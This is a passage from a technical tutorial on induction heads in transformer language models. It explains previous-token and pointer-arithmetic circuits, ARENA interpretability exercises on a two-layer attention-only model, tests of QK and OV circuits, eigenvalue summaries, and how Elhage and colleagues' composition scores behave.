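The head's values contain the position slots, so it writes (0.980, 0.007, 0.007, 0.007) into the pointer slots at position 4. The induction head's QK matrix shifts these numbers by one slot, which puts 0.980 in slot 2. It then compares them with each source's position slots at a strength of 5, giving the sources scores of 0, 4.90, 0.03 and 0.03. B gets 97.8 per cent of the attention, and the induction head copies it as before.

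In blocks for token, position and pointer slots, the matrices that differ from the first algorithm are

$$W_{QK}^1=\begin{pmatrix}5I&0&0\\0&-5I&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}, \quad W_{OV}^1=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&I&0\end{pmatrix}, \quad W_{QK}^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&5S^\top&0\end{pmatrix}$$

where $S$ moves each entry to the next slot and the identity blocks have the size of the slots they act on. The Q-composition product $W_{QK}^{2\top} W_{OV}^1$ has a single non-zero block, $5S$, which links positions to positions. A student who multiplies this product out to tokens through $W_E$ alone will get a table of zeros and may conclude that the heads don't compose.

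One slot per position is impractical for long texts, because a head has only 64 dimensions for its keys. The second exercise in the set from the Transformer Circuits Thread therefore uses sine and cosine pairs and builds the circuit in stages. Readers first write query and key matrices that match content, then ones that match the current position, then ones that match the previous position by rotating the position vector. Next they combine the content match with a penalty on the current position, which gives the duplicate-token head, and make that head copy eight dimensions of the position embedding. For the induction head they rotate the fetched position forwards instead of backwards. If the earlier copy was at position $m$, the score for source $j$ is

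$$\beta\,(R\,p_m)^\top p_j = \beta \cos(\alpha(m+1-j))$$

which is highest at $j = m+1$.

One sine and cosine pair isn't enough. If $\alpha$ is so small that the vector makes one full turn in 1,024 positions, the cosine for a neighbouring position is only 0.00002 lower, and a gap of 5 between the two positions' scores would need a $\beta$ above 260,000. If $\alpha$ is 90 degrees, neighbours are easy to tell apart, but the vector repeats every four positions. Using several frequencies at once avoids both problems.

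The third exercise is to give the previous-token version. Most of the solution is the four matrices in the first example. The rest is the previous-token head's own queries and keys, which use the backwards rotation.

### Telling the two types apart

Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, distinguish the types by the first head and by what each head has to match:

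| | K-composition type | Q-composition type |
|---|---|---|
| First head | previous-token head | duplicate-token head |
| First match | source is one position before destination | source and destination have the same token |
| What the first head carries | token embedding | position embedding |
| Where the induction head needs it | at B, for the key | at the second A, for the query |
| Second match | current token equals recorded token | source is one position after fetched position |
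| What the induction head copies | B | B |

Both types match tokens once and shift positions once, in opposite orders. They can behave differently when a token has several earlier copies. In A B A C A, the previous-token version gives B and C 49.5 per cent each. The pointer-arithmetic version fetches the average of the two earlier As' positions. With separate position slots, B and C still get 44 per cent each. With one slowly turning sine and cosine pair, the average of positions 1 and 3 points to position 2. Shifting that forward by one sends the induction head to position 3, which holds an A. A duplicate-token head could reduce this problem by favouring the nearest copy. *Duplicate token neurons in the first layer of GPT-2* describes such a head in GPT-2 small, whose attention to repeated tokens decays exponentially with distance.

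Q-composition can also match tokens instead of doing pointer arithmetic. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) studies masked diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens using the text on both sides. In A B … A [mask], the masked position has no token of its own to match, so its query has to come from first-layer heads. For induction heads that match the preceding token, the paper finds that the largest contribution to the attention score involves the previous-token head at both the mask and the source. These models therefore use Q- and K-composition together, and both the query and the key carry token information. The copying is less reliable than in the hand-built example. For one induction head, attending to a token makes that token's logit the highest for only about one in five tokens in the vocabulary.

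### Which position schemes allow which algorithm

The previous-token version needs positions only in the queries and keys of its first head. Pointer arithmetic also needs them in the first head's values, because a head moves information between positions only through its values. Whether a model can use pointer arithmetic therefore depends on where its designers put the position information:

| Position scheme | Positions reach | Previous-token version | Pointer arithmetic |
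|---|---|---|---|
| Added to the residual stream (GPT-2) | queries, keys and values | possible | possible |
| Added just before $W_Q$ and $W_K$ | queries and keys | possible | not directly |
| Rotary | queries and keys | possible | not directly |
| None | nothing | possible with an extra layer | not directly |

The 2021 models of Elhage and colleagues use the scheme in the second row, with fixed sine and cosine vectors. The two-layer model of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues uses a learned version, called shortformer. Rotary attention, common in newer models, rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. It keeps position out of the values just as well, but the matrix that compares two stream vectors then changes with the distance between their positions. Elhage and colleagues note that their scheme excludes pointer arithmetic without distorting the QK matrices in this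 way, which makes the weights easier to read.

A model might still derive positions itself. For example, a head that attends evenly to every position so far gives the start token a weight of $1/n$ at position $n$, which reveals $n$. The illustrated walkthrough *Induction heads* says that a model could in theory use such positions for pointer arithmetic, but its author knew of no evidence that any model does. The position would be in the stream only after the first layer, so a second layer would have to fetch it and a third layer, which a two-layer model lacks, would have to use it.

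The previous-token version can also use rederived positions. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) proves that a three-layer transformer with no position encoding can form an induction head. The first layer recovers the positions, the second contains the previous-token head and the third contains the induction head. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but doesn't show that training finds them.

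### Which one do trained models use?

In small models, the evidence favours the previous-token version. Olsson and colleagues report that induction heads in the models they studied rely mainly on K-composition, with some Q-composition. However, those models keep positions out of the values, so they had no direct way to use pointers. *Birth of a Transformer* is more informative because its model adds positions to the token embeddings, which makes both algorithms possible. Its first-layer head also learned to attend to the previous token. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes the same algorithm in a two-layer model with one head per layer, trained to recall the label that followed an item. These last two papers used synthetic training data, so their results may not carry over to models of ordinary text.

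It is less clear what GPT-2 does. Olsson and colleagues write that they have seen evidence of pointer arithmetic in it, but they don't name particular heads. GPT-2 small has candidates for the first step of both mechanisms. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* lists three duplicate-token heads and ten previous-token heads, as well as six induction heads in layers 5 to 7, counting from zero.

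Ji-An and colleagues don't settle the matter, but they concentrate on the Q-composition type and compare it with a model of human memory called contextual maintenance and retrieval (CMR). In CMR, recalling a word from a list brings back the context in which the person studied it, and that context prompts the words studied next. The duplicate-token head corresponds to retrieving the context, and the induction head corresponds to using it to find the next word. Ji-An and colleagues measured attention on repeated random tokens in 12 models, including GPT-2. The induction heads favoured tokens near the earlier copy, especially those after it, which matches the pattern in human recall. CMR fitted the 20 strongest induction heads with an average error of 0.11, compared with 1.0 for a bell curve with the same number of parameters.

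This fit is weak evidence for pointer arithmetic. A previous-token head that spreads its attention over several tokens would also make an induction head favour the neighbours of the right position. CMR also describes heads well in models with rotary attention, which keeps positions out of the values. Most of the 12 models use it, including the Pythia and Llama models. Ji-An and colleagues also write that earlier work, including that of Elhage and colleagues, had found both types in two-layer attention-only models, but the position scheme in Elhage and colleagues' models rules out pointer arithmetic.

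More recent work on GPT-2 points towards the previous-token version. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) uses the weights to rank the earlier heads that feed each later head. For all five induction heads it identifies, the top source of K-composition is L4H11 (layer 4, head 11), a previous-token head. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) provides evidence about the other route, pointer arithmetic. It predicts each head's output from token identities alone and measures how far the real output deviates. For L0H5, one of the duplicate-token heads, the deviation is 0.003, against a median of 0.272 across heads. This suggests L0H5 carries very little position information, though the paper warns that a component can be easy to decode even when it contributes little variance. Five heads in layers 1 and 2 do write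 position information, but the paper describes them as re-encoding the destination's own position, whereas pointer arithmetic needs the position of the earlier copy.

GPT-2 may still use pointer arithmetic, since one induction head can use both algorithms at once. We can distinguish the two by removing the first head's output from only one of the induction head's inputs. In the A B C A example, removing it from the keys cuts the attention to B from 98 to 25 per cent in the previous-token version and leaves pointer arithmetic unaffected. Removing it from the queries instead reduces the attention to B in the pointer-arithmetic version and leaves the previous-token version unaffected.

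## What do courses have students find in the weights of a two-layer model?

The hand-built heads in the last two sections have weights full of zeros and ones. A trained model has millions of weights with no obvious pattern, and students have to test whether those weights implement the same algorithm. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, teaches this in exercise set 1.2, "Intro to Mechanistic Interpretability". Students do it right after a set in which they build and train a transformer, and both sets are compulsory. They then choose among six optional sets, one of which covers the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small.

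Set 1.2 has four parts, according to *Introduction to mechanistic interpretability*, a third-party companion by arena-in-12-weeks. In the first two, students load GPT-2 small, inspect its activations, and look for induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model. The last two introduce hooks, which are functions that read or replace an activation while the model runs, and then cover ablation, logit attribution, and the QK and OV circuits.

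### The model and what it lacks

The small model has two layers of 12 heads each, a width of 768 and a head size of 64. It uses the tokenizer of another language model, GPT-NeoX-20B, with a vocabulary of 50,278 tokens, and accepts up to 2,048 tokens at a time. Its 24 heads have about 4.7 million weights, roughly an eighth as many as the embedding matrix.

The two-layer model has no MLPs. Elhage and colleagues point out that an MLP's nonlinear function prevents an analyst from multiplying weights straight through it, and they found it much harder to form hypotheses about individual neurons than about heads. The model also has no LayerNorm, so a student can add up the heads' contributions to a logit and get the exact total.

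Biases matter less, and Elhage and colleagues drop them because a residual stream dimension that always equals 1 could replace them, and because in attention-only models they mostly end up as constants added to the logits. Leaving them out also spares beginners several extra terms in every product.

The model uses the shortformer position scheme, which keeps positional information out of the values. This rules out simple pointer arithmetic, so the student has only one algorithm to look for. According to arena-in-12-weeks, induction heads also form two to three times earlier in training under this scheme.

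### Finding the heads

Students first run the model on a start token followed by a block of $N$ random tokens that appears twice. The model can't have memorized a random block, so any improvement on the second copy must come from the preceding text. Students compare the loss on the two copies, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. On the first copy, no model can average below $\ln 50{,}278 \approx 10.8$, and one trained on ordinary text will do worse because its predictions favour tokens that are likely in ordinary text. On the second copy, a perfect induction circuit could bring the loss close to zero.

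*induction_experiment.py*, a learner's script built on ARENA's code, sets up a control for this test. It generates 64 texts with repeated blocks of 63 tokens, then replaces the second copy in each with new random tokens. If the model does better only when the block repeats, it must be using the first copy. The loss doesn't show which heads are responsible, so students look at the attention patterns.

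With the start token at position 0, the second copy fills positions $N+1$ to $2N$. The token at position $i$ also appears at $i-N$, and an induction head should attend to the position after that, $i-N+1$. On a plot with destinations as rows and sources as columns, this makes a stripe $N-1$ cells to the left of the main diagonal. The induction score is the average attention on the stripe:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=N+1}^{2N} A_{i,\;i-(N-1)}$$

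A head that put all its attention on the expected positions would score 1. With $N = 50$, a head that spread its attention evenly over all available positions would score about 0.014. Students can score other heads the same way. A previous-token head gives a stripe one cell left of the diagonal, a current-token head gives the diagonal, and a head that attends to the start token gives a bright first column.

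In this model, L1H4 and L1H10 usually have strong induction scores, and L0H7 is a prominent previous-token head. Layers are numbered from zero, so L0H7 is in the first layer and the two induction heads are in the second.

As arena-in-12-weeks explains, ARENA's notebook instead averages the whole diagonal, which also includes two destinations in the first copy, where there is nothing to match yet. For $N = 50$ the diagonal has 52 cells, so a perfect induction head could score as little as $50/52 \approx 0.96$. But one of the two extra cells is attention to the start token, where induction heads often attend when they find no match, so the score may drop by less. The ranking of the heads stays the same.

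The score is safer to learn from its formula than from a description in words. *Induction*, a chapter of online notes by Demidov and Goswami (2024), describes an equivalent "prefix matching score" as attention from a token back to the tokens that preceded the same token in earlier repeats. Taken literally, that means position $i-N-1$, two cells away from the correct stripe.

A high score also describes a head's behavior only on this type of text. On ordinary prose, L1H4 can look like a head that attends to the first token. arena-in-12-weeks has students repeat the search with new blocks and other block lengths. It also has them shuffle the second copy, which should weaken the stripe.

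### From attention patterns to weights

*ARENA week 4 • Intro to Mech Interp*, an unofficial guide to the exercises, arranges the evidence in three ascending levels. Attention patterns provide clues, attribution measures a head's contribution, and weights show the mechanism.

Direct logit attribution multiplies a head's output by the row of $W_U$ for the correct next token, which gives the amount the head added to that token's logit. A head could attend to the right position and still write nothing useful. *Induction circuits*, a learner's notes on the material, warns that attention patterns alone can't establish that the model uses what a head attends to. The notes also recommend ablating a head by replacing its output with an average instead of zeros, because zeros put the model in a state unlike those that occur in normal use.

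In one exercise from arena-in-12-weeks, students rebuild the attention pattern of L1H4 from its queries and keys. They print the largest difference between their pattern and the model's, and check that every row sums to 1. These checks confirm that their formula is right, but the queries and keys still come from one text.

To get an account that covers every text, students need to go back to the weight matrices. The mechanism described in the last section makes three claims about these heads, and each one corresponds to a product of weights. Here $W_{pos}$ has one position vector per column:

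| Claim | Product | Shape | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0H7 attends to the previous token | $W_{pos}^\top W_{QK}^{0.7} W_{pos}$ | 2,048 × 2,048 | after the softmax, a stripe one cell left of the diagonal |
| L1H4 matches the current token with the recorded one | $W_E^\top W_{QK}^{1.4} W_{OV}^{0.7} W_E$ | 50,278 × 50,278 | largest entry of each row on the diagonal |
| L1H4 copies the token it attends to | $W_U W_{OV}^{1.4} W_E$ | 50,278 × 50,278 | largest entry of each column on the diagonal |

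### Testing whether the induction heads copy

The copying test uses the OV circuit, $C = W_U W_{OV} W_E$. If the head copies token $a$, the largest number in column $a$ should be $C_{aa}$, the effect on $a$'s own logit. The top-1 accuracy is the share of tokens that pass:

$$\text{top-1} = \frac{1}{50{,}278}\,\bigl|\{\,a : C_{aa} \ge C_{ca} \text{ for every token } c\,\}\bigr|$$

A matrix of random numbers would pass this test for about one token in 50,278. In June 2023, the GitHub user Mihonarium posted code that computes this accuracy and a more lenient top-5 version. The top-5 version accepts a token if its own logit is among the five that rise most. This is reasonable because many words have several tokens that differ only in a capital letter or a leading space, and a head that boosts "Ralph" slightly more than " Ralph" is still copying.

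The full table would take about 10 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. Students can avoid storing it by keeping $W_U W_O$ and $W_V W_E$ as separate factors, each with 50,278 × 64 entries, and multiplying out a few columns at a time.

Mihonarium also adds the OV matrices of L1H4 and L1H10. The model adds the outputs of heads in the same layer, and on repeated text both heads attend to the same position, so the summed matrix is closer to what the model uses. Suppose that for some token, one head adds 2 to the token's own logit, 3 to the logit of X and nothing to that of Y, while the other adds 2, 0 and 3. The token fails the test for each head separately, but passes for the sum, which adds 4, 3 and 3. The unweighted sum assumes that both heads attend to the token equally. If one gives it 0.9 of its attention and the other 0.3, their OV matrices should be multiplied by those weights before they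 are added.

The sum can also have rank 128, twice the limit for one head. But 64 dimensions are enough in principle, so that limit alone doesn't explain a single head's failures. Even two dimensions would be enough if the tokens could be placed freely. If all 50,278 were at different points on a circle centered at the origin, each one's dot product with itself would be larger than with any other. A trained head, however, must work with embeddings and unembeddings that the rest of the model also uses.

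Mihonarium's code contains an experiment that could measure this limit. It keeps the model's $W_E$ and $W_U$, replaces a head's $W_O$ and $W_V$ with random matrices, and trains those matrices for 120,000 steps to copy as many tokens as possible. If the trained pair copied far more tokens than L1H4 does, rank alone could not explain L1H4's failures. The code comes without results, so running it would be a good follow-up experiment for students. The masked diffusion models described earlier suggest that a real induction head by itself can fall well short of perfect copying.

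The sizes of the diagonal entries are harder to interpret than their ranks. *an induction head in disguise chasing grammar in a character*, a post on another small model, found that the lengths of the embedding and unembedding vectors dominated the raw values, so it divided each diagonal entry by the lengths of that token's two vectors. Of these two lengths, only the unembedding's affects the top-1 test. The embedding's length scales a whole column equally, but a token with a very long row in $W_U$ can have the largest entry in many other tokens' columns.

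### Testing the previous-token head

The score in L0H7 has four parts, because both the destination and the source supply a token embedding $x$ and a position vector $p$:

$$8\,s_{ij} = (x_i + p_i)^\top W_{QK}\,(x_j + p_j)$$

Only the term $p_i^\top W_{QK}\, p_j$ is independent of the text. Students can compute it for all pairs of positions, divide by 8, mask later positions and apply the softmax to get the attention pattern the head would have if tokens had no influence. The average of the cells one step left of the diagonal measures how strongly positions alone direct the head to the previous token. Farrell's figures for the look-back-two head, given earlier, come from the same kind of calculation on a different two-layer model.

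Division by 8 is essential here. At a position with 999 other sources whose scores are all equal, the previous token needs a lead of about 9.1 to get 90 per cent of the attention, while a lead of 1.14 gives it only 0.3 per cent. Without the division, a head whose true lead is 1.14 appears to have a lead of 9.1, so a head that barely attends to the previous token at that position looks like a nearly perfect previous-token head.

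The other three parts of the score may still pull attention elsewhere on real text. Students can check this by comparing the positions-only pattern with the head's actual pattern on random tokens. If both have a strong stripe in the same place, the tokens have little effect on the pattern.

### Splitting the induction head's scores

The score of L1H4 splits into the 196 terms counted earlier. A student can run the model on a repeated block, store the 14 parts of the head's input, and compute every term for every pair of positions. Checking that the 196 terms add up to the head's actual score catches most coding errors. If the two-head account is right, the term that pairs the token embedding on the query side with the output of L0H7 on the key side should stand out.

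Students can rank the terms by how much each one varies across sources, for example by its standard deviation for a fixed destination. This is a better guide than the term's average, because a term that adds 20 to every source's score has no effect on attention, while one that adds 5 to the matching source alone has a large effect.

Unlike the split, which shows which components matter on one text, the K-composition product shows what they compare on any text. In the product $W_E^\top W_{QK}^{1.4} W_{OV}^{0.7} W_E$, the entry in row $b$ and column $a$ is the score, before the division by 8, between a destination token $b$ and a source whose predecessor was $a$, assuming L0H7 attended entirely to that predecessor. If L1H4 matches tokens to themselves, the largest entry in row $b$ should be in column $b$. The accuracy is again the share of tokens that pass this test, which students can repeat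 for L1H10.

This matching test compares entries along a row because they represent different sources seen from one destination, which share a softmax. The copying test compares entries down a column because they represent different output tokens after attention to one source, which share the softmax over logits. Searching in the other direction also gives a number for either test, but it measures something else.

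A high matching accuracy would not show that L0H7 attends to the previous token, because the product contains no attention pattern. The positional test checks this. High accuracy also would not show that the match is large enough to outweigh the other 195 terms, which the split of the scores checks.

### The eigenvalue test

Elhage and colleagues summarize copying differently, with one number for a whole head. An eigenvector of a matrix $M$ is a vector $v$ that $M$ only rescales, so $Mv = \lambda v$, where $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. For an OV circuit, $v$ assigns a weight to every token. A positive eigenvalue means attending to this weighted mixture of tokens raises the logits of the same mixture. Usually some weights are positive and others negative. For example, singular words might have positive weights and plural words negative ones, so attending to a word of either kind raises the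 logits of its own kind and lowers those of the other.

An OV circuit has 50,278 eigenvalues, but at most 64 of them are non-zero. Since $AB$ and $BA$ have the same non-zero eigenvalues, students can get them from the 64 × 64 matrix $W_V W_E W_U W_O$ without ever building the large table. One way to combine them is

$$\frac{\sum_k \lambda_k}{\sum_k |\lambda_k|}$$

which is 1 if all of them are positive and −1 if all are negative. A random matrix should come out near 0, because it has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones.

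The same calculation works for matching, with the K-composition product in place of the OV circuit. When Elhage and colleagues plotted heads by both measures, all the induction heads were in the corner where matching and copying are both strongly positive. They had selected these heads for their large K-composition, but the heads could still have failed the test, because a large product can have mostly negative eigenvalues and the selection didn't require the OV circuits to have positive ones.

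However, positive eigenvalues don't prove that a head copies every token. Elhage and colleagues warn that a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some tokens when the head attends to them. A vocabulary of two tokens is enough to show this:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 3 \\ -2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix has eigenvalues 2 and 1, so it gets a perfect 1 on the summary measure. Attending to the first token raises that token's logit by 4, as copying should. Attending to the second lowers that token's own logit by 1 and raises the first token's by 3. Top-1 accuracy is therefore 50 per cent. This can happen because the eigenvectors, $(3,-2)$ and $(1,-1)$, are only about 11 degrees apart. If they were perpendicular, positive eigenvalues would guarantee that no token lowered its own logit.

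The measure can also miss copying that is really there. Take

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -2 \\ -2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

with eigenvalues 1 and −3 and a summary measure of −0.5. This is the identity matrix with 2 subtracted from every entry. The softmax ignores a constant added to all logits, so the head changes the model's probabilities exactly as the identity would, and it copies both tokens. Top-1 accuracy is 100 per cent. Subtracting each column's average before computing the eigenvalues removes the problem.

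The sum of the eigenvalues equals the sum of the diagonal entries, so a positive sum means that tokens raise their own logits on average. Elhage and colleagues call positive eigenvalues strong evidence of copying and report that this test agrees with manual inspection in their models. They keep the definition of copying loose because some heads in slightly larger models copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose pronouns and verb forms. Such a head may fail the top-1 test for most tokens and still have positive eigenvalues. Top-1 accuracy is more relevant for an induction head that must continue random sequences, because it has to copy exact tokens.

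### Other ways to teach the circuit

The arena-in-12-weeks material explains the induction circuit before students look for it. This makes the work manageable in a few sessions, but it gives them little practice in forming a hypothesis.

In the exercises from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, the source of the hand-built heads in earlier sections, students instead start with an algorithm and choose weights that implement it. These exercises are probably the best preparation for reading a composition product, because the student chose the purpose of every non-zero entry. But they give no practice with trained weights, where no single entry means much.

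The blog Fruit of Preterition has a looser version. Readers design an induction head from two attention layers, but they may write any fact about a token into the residual stream without assigning it to particular dimensions. The only constraint is which positions can supply which information. This leaves out the linear algebra and focuses on the order in which information moves, which confuses many beginners.

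Demidov and Goswami's chapter explains the QK and OV circuits in words, summarizes research on how induction heads form during training, and links to a notebook where readers can try their own texts on a small model. It is quick to read, but it misdescribes the previous-token head. In its example, that head searches the text for an earlier "cat" and retrieves the "sat" that followed. The induction head does that search, and a reader who had written the weights by hand would notice the mistake.

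The illustrated walkthrough *Induction heads* has a shorter version that focuses on intuition and a longer one that adds the mathematics and some guidance on reverse-engineering the circuit in a real model. Callum McDougall, who wrote the walkthrough, also hosts ARENA's exercise repository.

TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo* is a notebook that tries to replicate Wang and colleagues' analysis of GPT-2 small. Students can run every step on a model that people have actually used, but it has the MLPs and LayerNorm that the two-layer exercises avoid.

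McDougall also ran monthly algorithmic challenges at ARENA, which inspired Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*. Each puzzle provides a starter notebook and the weights of a small network trained on a simple task, and the player has to work out the algorithm the network uses. In one puzzle, the network takes 10 tokens from a vocabulary of 10 symbols and predicts how many different symbols there are. In another, it outputs the largest number in a list. The puzzles come closest to research because the player doesn't know the mechanism in advance, and a student who has only followed worked exercises may find that discovering it is the hard part. The puzzles paused from June to August 2026, with the next due in September.

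Some courses place little emphasis on the original mathematics. On a Northeastern reading list, the 2024 primer on the inner workings of language models is required and the paper by Elhage and colleagues is supplementary, with the comment "Dense but foundational."

### What learners report

*Find the induction heads in GPT-2* is a learner's account of an exercise that took around eight hours, most of it spent on ARENA's material. Demidov, one of the Bau Lab chapter's two student authors, found the original induction-heads paper easy and engaging to read, but had the most trouble understanding how an induction head works.

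These reports come from people who finished the work and chose to write about it, so they can't show how many others gave up or which route teaches best. They also contain little about weights. The eight-hour exercise's author lists checking attention patterns and logit attribution among the skills learned, but not multiplying out a QK or OV circuit. The arena-in-12-weeks session requires only the first two parts of the set and leaves the weight exercises as a next step. A student can therefore complete that session and correctly identify all three heads without multiplying two weight matrices.

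## What does a composition score measure?

The tests in the last section start from heads that students have already found by their attention patterns. A search from scratch is larger. Each of the 144 pairs of a first-layer and a second-layer head can compose in three ways, so there are 432 possible connections. Elhage and colleagues give each connection a number computed from the weights alone. This composition score compares the size of the product of two heads' matrices with the sizes of the matrices themselves. For an earlier head $g$ and a later head $h$:

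$$\text{Q: } \frac{\|W_{QK}^{h\top} W_{OV}^g\|_F}{\|W_{QK}^{h}\|_F\,\|W_{OV}^g\|_F}, \qquad
\text{K: } \frac{\|W_{QK}^{h} W_{OV}^g\|_F}{\|W_{QK}^{h}\|_F\,\|W_{OV}^g\|_F}, \qquad
\text{V: } \frac{\|W_{OV}^{h} W_{OV}^g\|_F}{\|W_{OV}^{h}\|_F\,\|W_{OV}^g\|_F}$$

The Frobenius norm $\|M\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $M$. The norm of a product never exceeds the product of the norms, so the composition score lies between 0 and 1. A K-composition score of 0 means that nothing $g$ writes can affect $h$'s attention scores through the keys.

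### The same scores in code

Most students compute these scores with TransformerLens, which uses the row convention. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.components* notes that weights multiply from the left in the paper and from the right in the library. The source code, reproduced in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py*, always puts the earlier head's OV matrix first. In the table, each column uses its own convention's matrices:

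| | Column convention (paper) | Row convention (TransformerLens) |
|---|---|---|
| $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ | 64 × 768 | 768 × 64 |
| $W_O$ | 768 × 64 | 64 × 768 |
| $W_{QK}$ | $W_Q^\top W_K$ | $W_Q W_K^\top$ (the same matrix) |
| $W_{OV}$ | $W_O W_V$ | $W_V W_O$ (the transpose) |
| Product for Q | $W_{QK}^{h\top} W_{OV}^g$ | $W_{OV}^g W_{QK}^h$ |
| Product for K | $W_{QK}^{h} W_{OV}^g$ | $W_{OV}^g W_{QK}^{h\top}$ |
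| Product for V | $W_{OV}^{h} W_{OV}^g$ | $W_{OV}^g W_{OV}^h$ |

The transpose on $W_{QK}$ moves from the Q formula to the K formula. Transposing the paper's products reverses the order of their factors but leaves their norms unchanged. The Q product becomes $W_{OV}^{g\top} W_{QK}^h$, and the K product becomes $W_{OV}^{g\top} W_{QK}^{h\top}$. Since $W_{OV}^{g\top}$ is the OV matrix in the row convention, these are the products in the right-hand column.

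If a student copies the paper's formulas into code that uses row vectors and reverses only the order of the factors, the code will label every Q-composition score as K-composition and vice versa, and it won't raise a shape error.

The library's function returns an array indexed by the earlier head's layer and number, then the later head's. It enters a placeholder zero for any pair in which the second head isn't in a later layer than the first. For a two-layer model, 432 of the array's 576 entries are placeholders, so the average over the whole array is a quarter of the average over valid pairs.

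### What random heads score

A score of 0.05 means little until we know what two unrelated heads would get. Write $G$ for $W_{OV}^g$ and $H$ for the matrix that multiplies it in the column convention. The singular value decomposition splits each matrix into separate channels. Channel $j$ of $G$ writes along a unit vector $u_j$ with strength $\gamma_j$, its singular value. Channel $i$ of $H$ reads along a unit vector $z_i$ with strength $\eta_i$. The blog post *formalizing composition* expands the norm of the product in these terms, and dividing by the other two norms gives

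$$\text{score}^2 = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \eta_i^2\,\gamma_j^2\,(z_i^\top u_j)^2}{\sum_{i,j} \eta_i^2\,\gamma_j^2}$$

The squared score is therefore an average of the squared cosines between the directions $g$ writes and the directions $h$ reads, with stronger channels weighted more heavily. The score is 1 only if every cosine is 1 or −1, which is possible only if each matrix has a single channel.

Now give one of the heads a random orientation in a stream of width $d$. Each squared cosine then averages $1/d$, because the $d$ squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1 and a random vector favours none of them. A weighted average of such terms also averages $1/d$:

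$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{score}^2\right] = \frac{1}{d}, \qquad \frac{1}{\sqrt{768}} \approx 0.036$$

The expected squared score is the same for any rank and any set of singular values, but the spread around it depends on both. For heads with 64 equal singular values, a normal approximation in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* implies that random scores have a standard deviation of about 0.0004. If one channel dominates each head, the score is close to the absolute value of a single cosine. About one in 20 such scores would exceed 0.072, twice the baseline, by chance, or roughly 20 out of 432.

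Elhage and colleagues subtract the average score of random matrices of the same shapes, which they estimated by experiment. This corrects for the baseline but not for the spread of random scores. Students can estimate both for a particular pair of matrices by inserting a random rotation $R$ between them and computing the score of $HRG$ for a few hundred choices of $R$. Each rotation randomizes how the channels line up without changing their strengths.

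### Wide and narrow channels

Suppose two heads have rank 64 and all their non-zero singular values equal 1, so each matrix has norm 8. If $h$ reads exactly the 64 directions that $g$ writes, the product also has norm 8, and the score is $8/(8 \times 8) = 1/8$. If they share $k$ directions and the rest are perpendicular, the score is $\sqrt{k}/64$:

| Shared directions | Score | Score minus baseline |
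|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.036 |
| 1 | 0.016 | −0.020 |
| 5 | 0.035 | −0.001 |
| 6 | 0.038 | +0.002 |
| 16 | 0.063 | +0.026 |
| 64 | 0.125 | +0.089 |

A pair of heads with one perfectly aligned channel and no other overlap scores 1/64, less than half the score of a random pair. Random heads share no direction exactly, but each of the 64 directions that one head writes overlaps slightly with each of the 64 that the other reads, and together these overlaps are equivalent to about 5.3 shared directions. The score therefore doesn't distinguish many slight overlaps from a few clean channels.

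Such a channel can still matter a great deal. A single direction can carry a yes-or-no signal, such as whether a token ends a proper noun, and that signal can determine where the later head attends.

The hand-built pair that looks two tokens back has the same problem. Its OV matrices each have norm 2, and the only nonzero entry in their product is a 1, so the V-composition score is 1/4. With a residual stream of width 16, the random baseline is also 1/4, so subtracting it leaves zero, even though the number $a_0$ passes through both heads.

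Induction is relatively easy to detect with the score. The induction head has to recognize any token in a vocabulary of 50,000, so its keys must receive a fairly detailed record of the previous token, which probably takes many dimensions. Pointer arithmetic is harder to detect because, with two sine and cosine pairs, it needs only four directions. If the heads shared nothing else, the score would be 2/64, or 0.031.

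Unequal singular values also allow one strong shared direction to get the same score as 64 equal ones. Suppose the one shared direction has a singular value of 3 in each head and the other 63 still have 1. The score is then $9/(9+63)$, which is again 1/8.

### Other ways to measure the overlap

Before it discusses the Frobenius norm, *formalizing composition* sets out three requirements for a score. It should be 1 when $H$ maps no non-zero output of $G$ to zero, and 0 when $H$ maps every output of $G$ to zero. In between, it should rise smoothly with the overlap. The post first tries the share of output dimensions that $H$ doesn't erase:

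$$C = 1 - \frac{\dim(\operatorname{im} G \cap \ker H)}{\dim(\operatorname{im} G)}$$

Here $\operatorname{im} G$ is the set of possible outputs of $G$, and $\ker H$ is the set of vectors that $H$ maps to zero. This measure meets the first two requirements but changes in jumps, and the post rejects it as too coarse for trained weights. For an attention head, the outputs of $G$ fill 64 dimensions and the kernel of $H$ fills 704, which add up to the full 768. Two such spaces normally meet only at zero, so almost every pair of heads would get a perfect 1, even if the outputs of $G$ barely overlap with the inputs that affect $H$.

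The post then describes an alternative from Nick Turner and Jack Strand, who keep the norm of the product but divide by something smaller. With both sets of singular values in descending order, their score is

$$\frac{\|HG\|_F}{\sqrt{\sum_k \eta_k^2\,\gamma_k^2}}$$

The denominator is the largest norm the product could have, given the singular values. A pair scores 1 when both heads use the same directions in the same order of strength. In the example with equal singular values, every score becomes eight times larger. Full overlap scores 1, one shared direction scores 0.125, and a random pair scores about 0.29, so a pair with one shared direction is still below the random baseline. The new score does separate the two pairs that tied at 1/8, since the pair with one strong channel now scores $9/12 = 0.75$ and the pair with 64 equal channels scores 1. But the random baseline now varies between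 pairs because it depends on their singular values.

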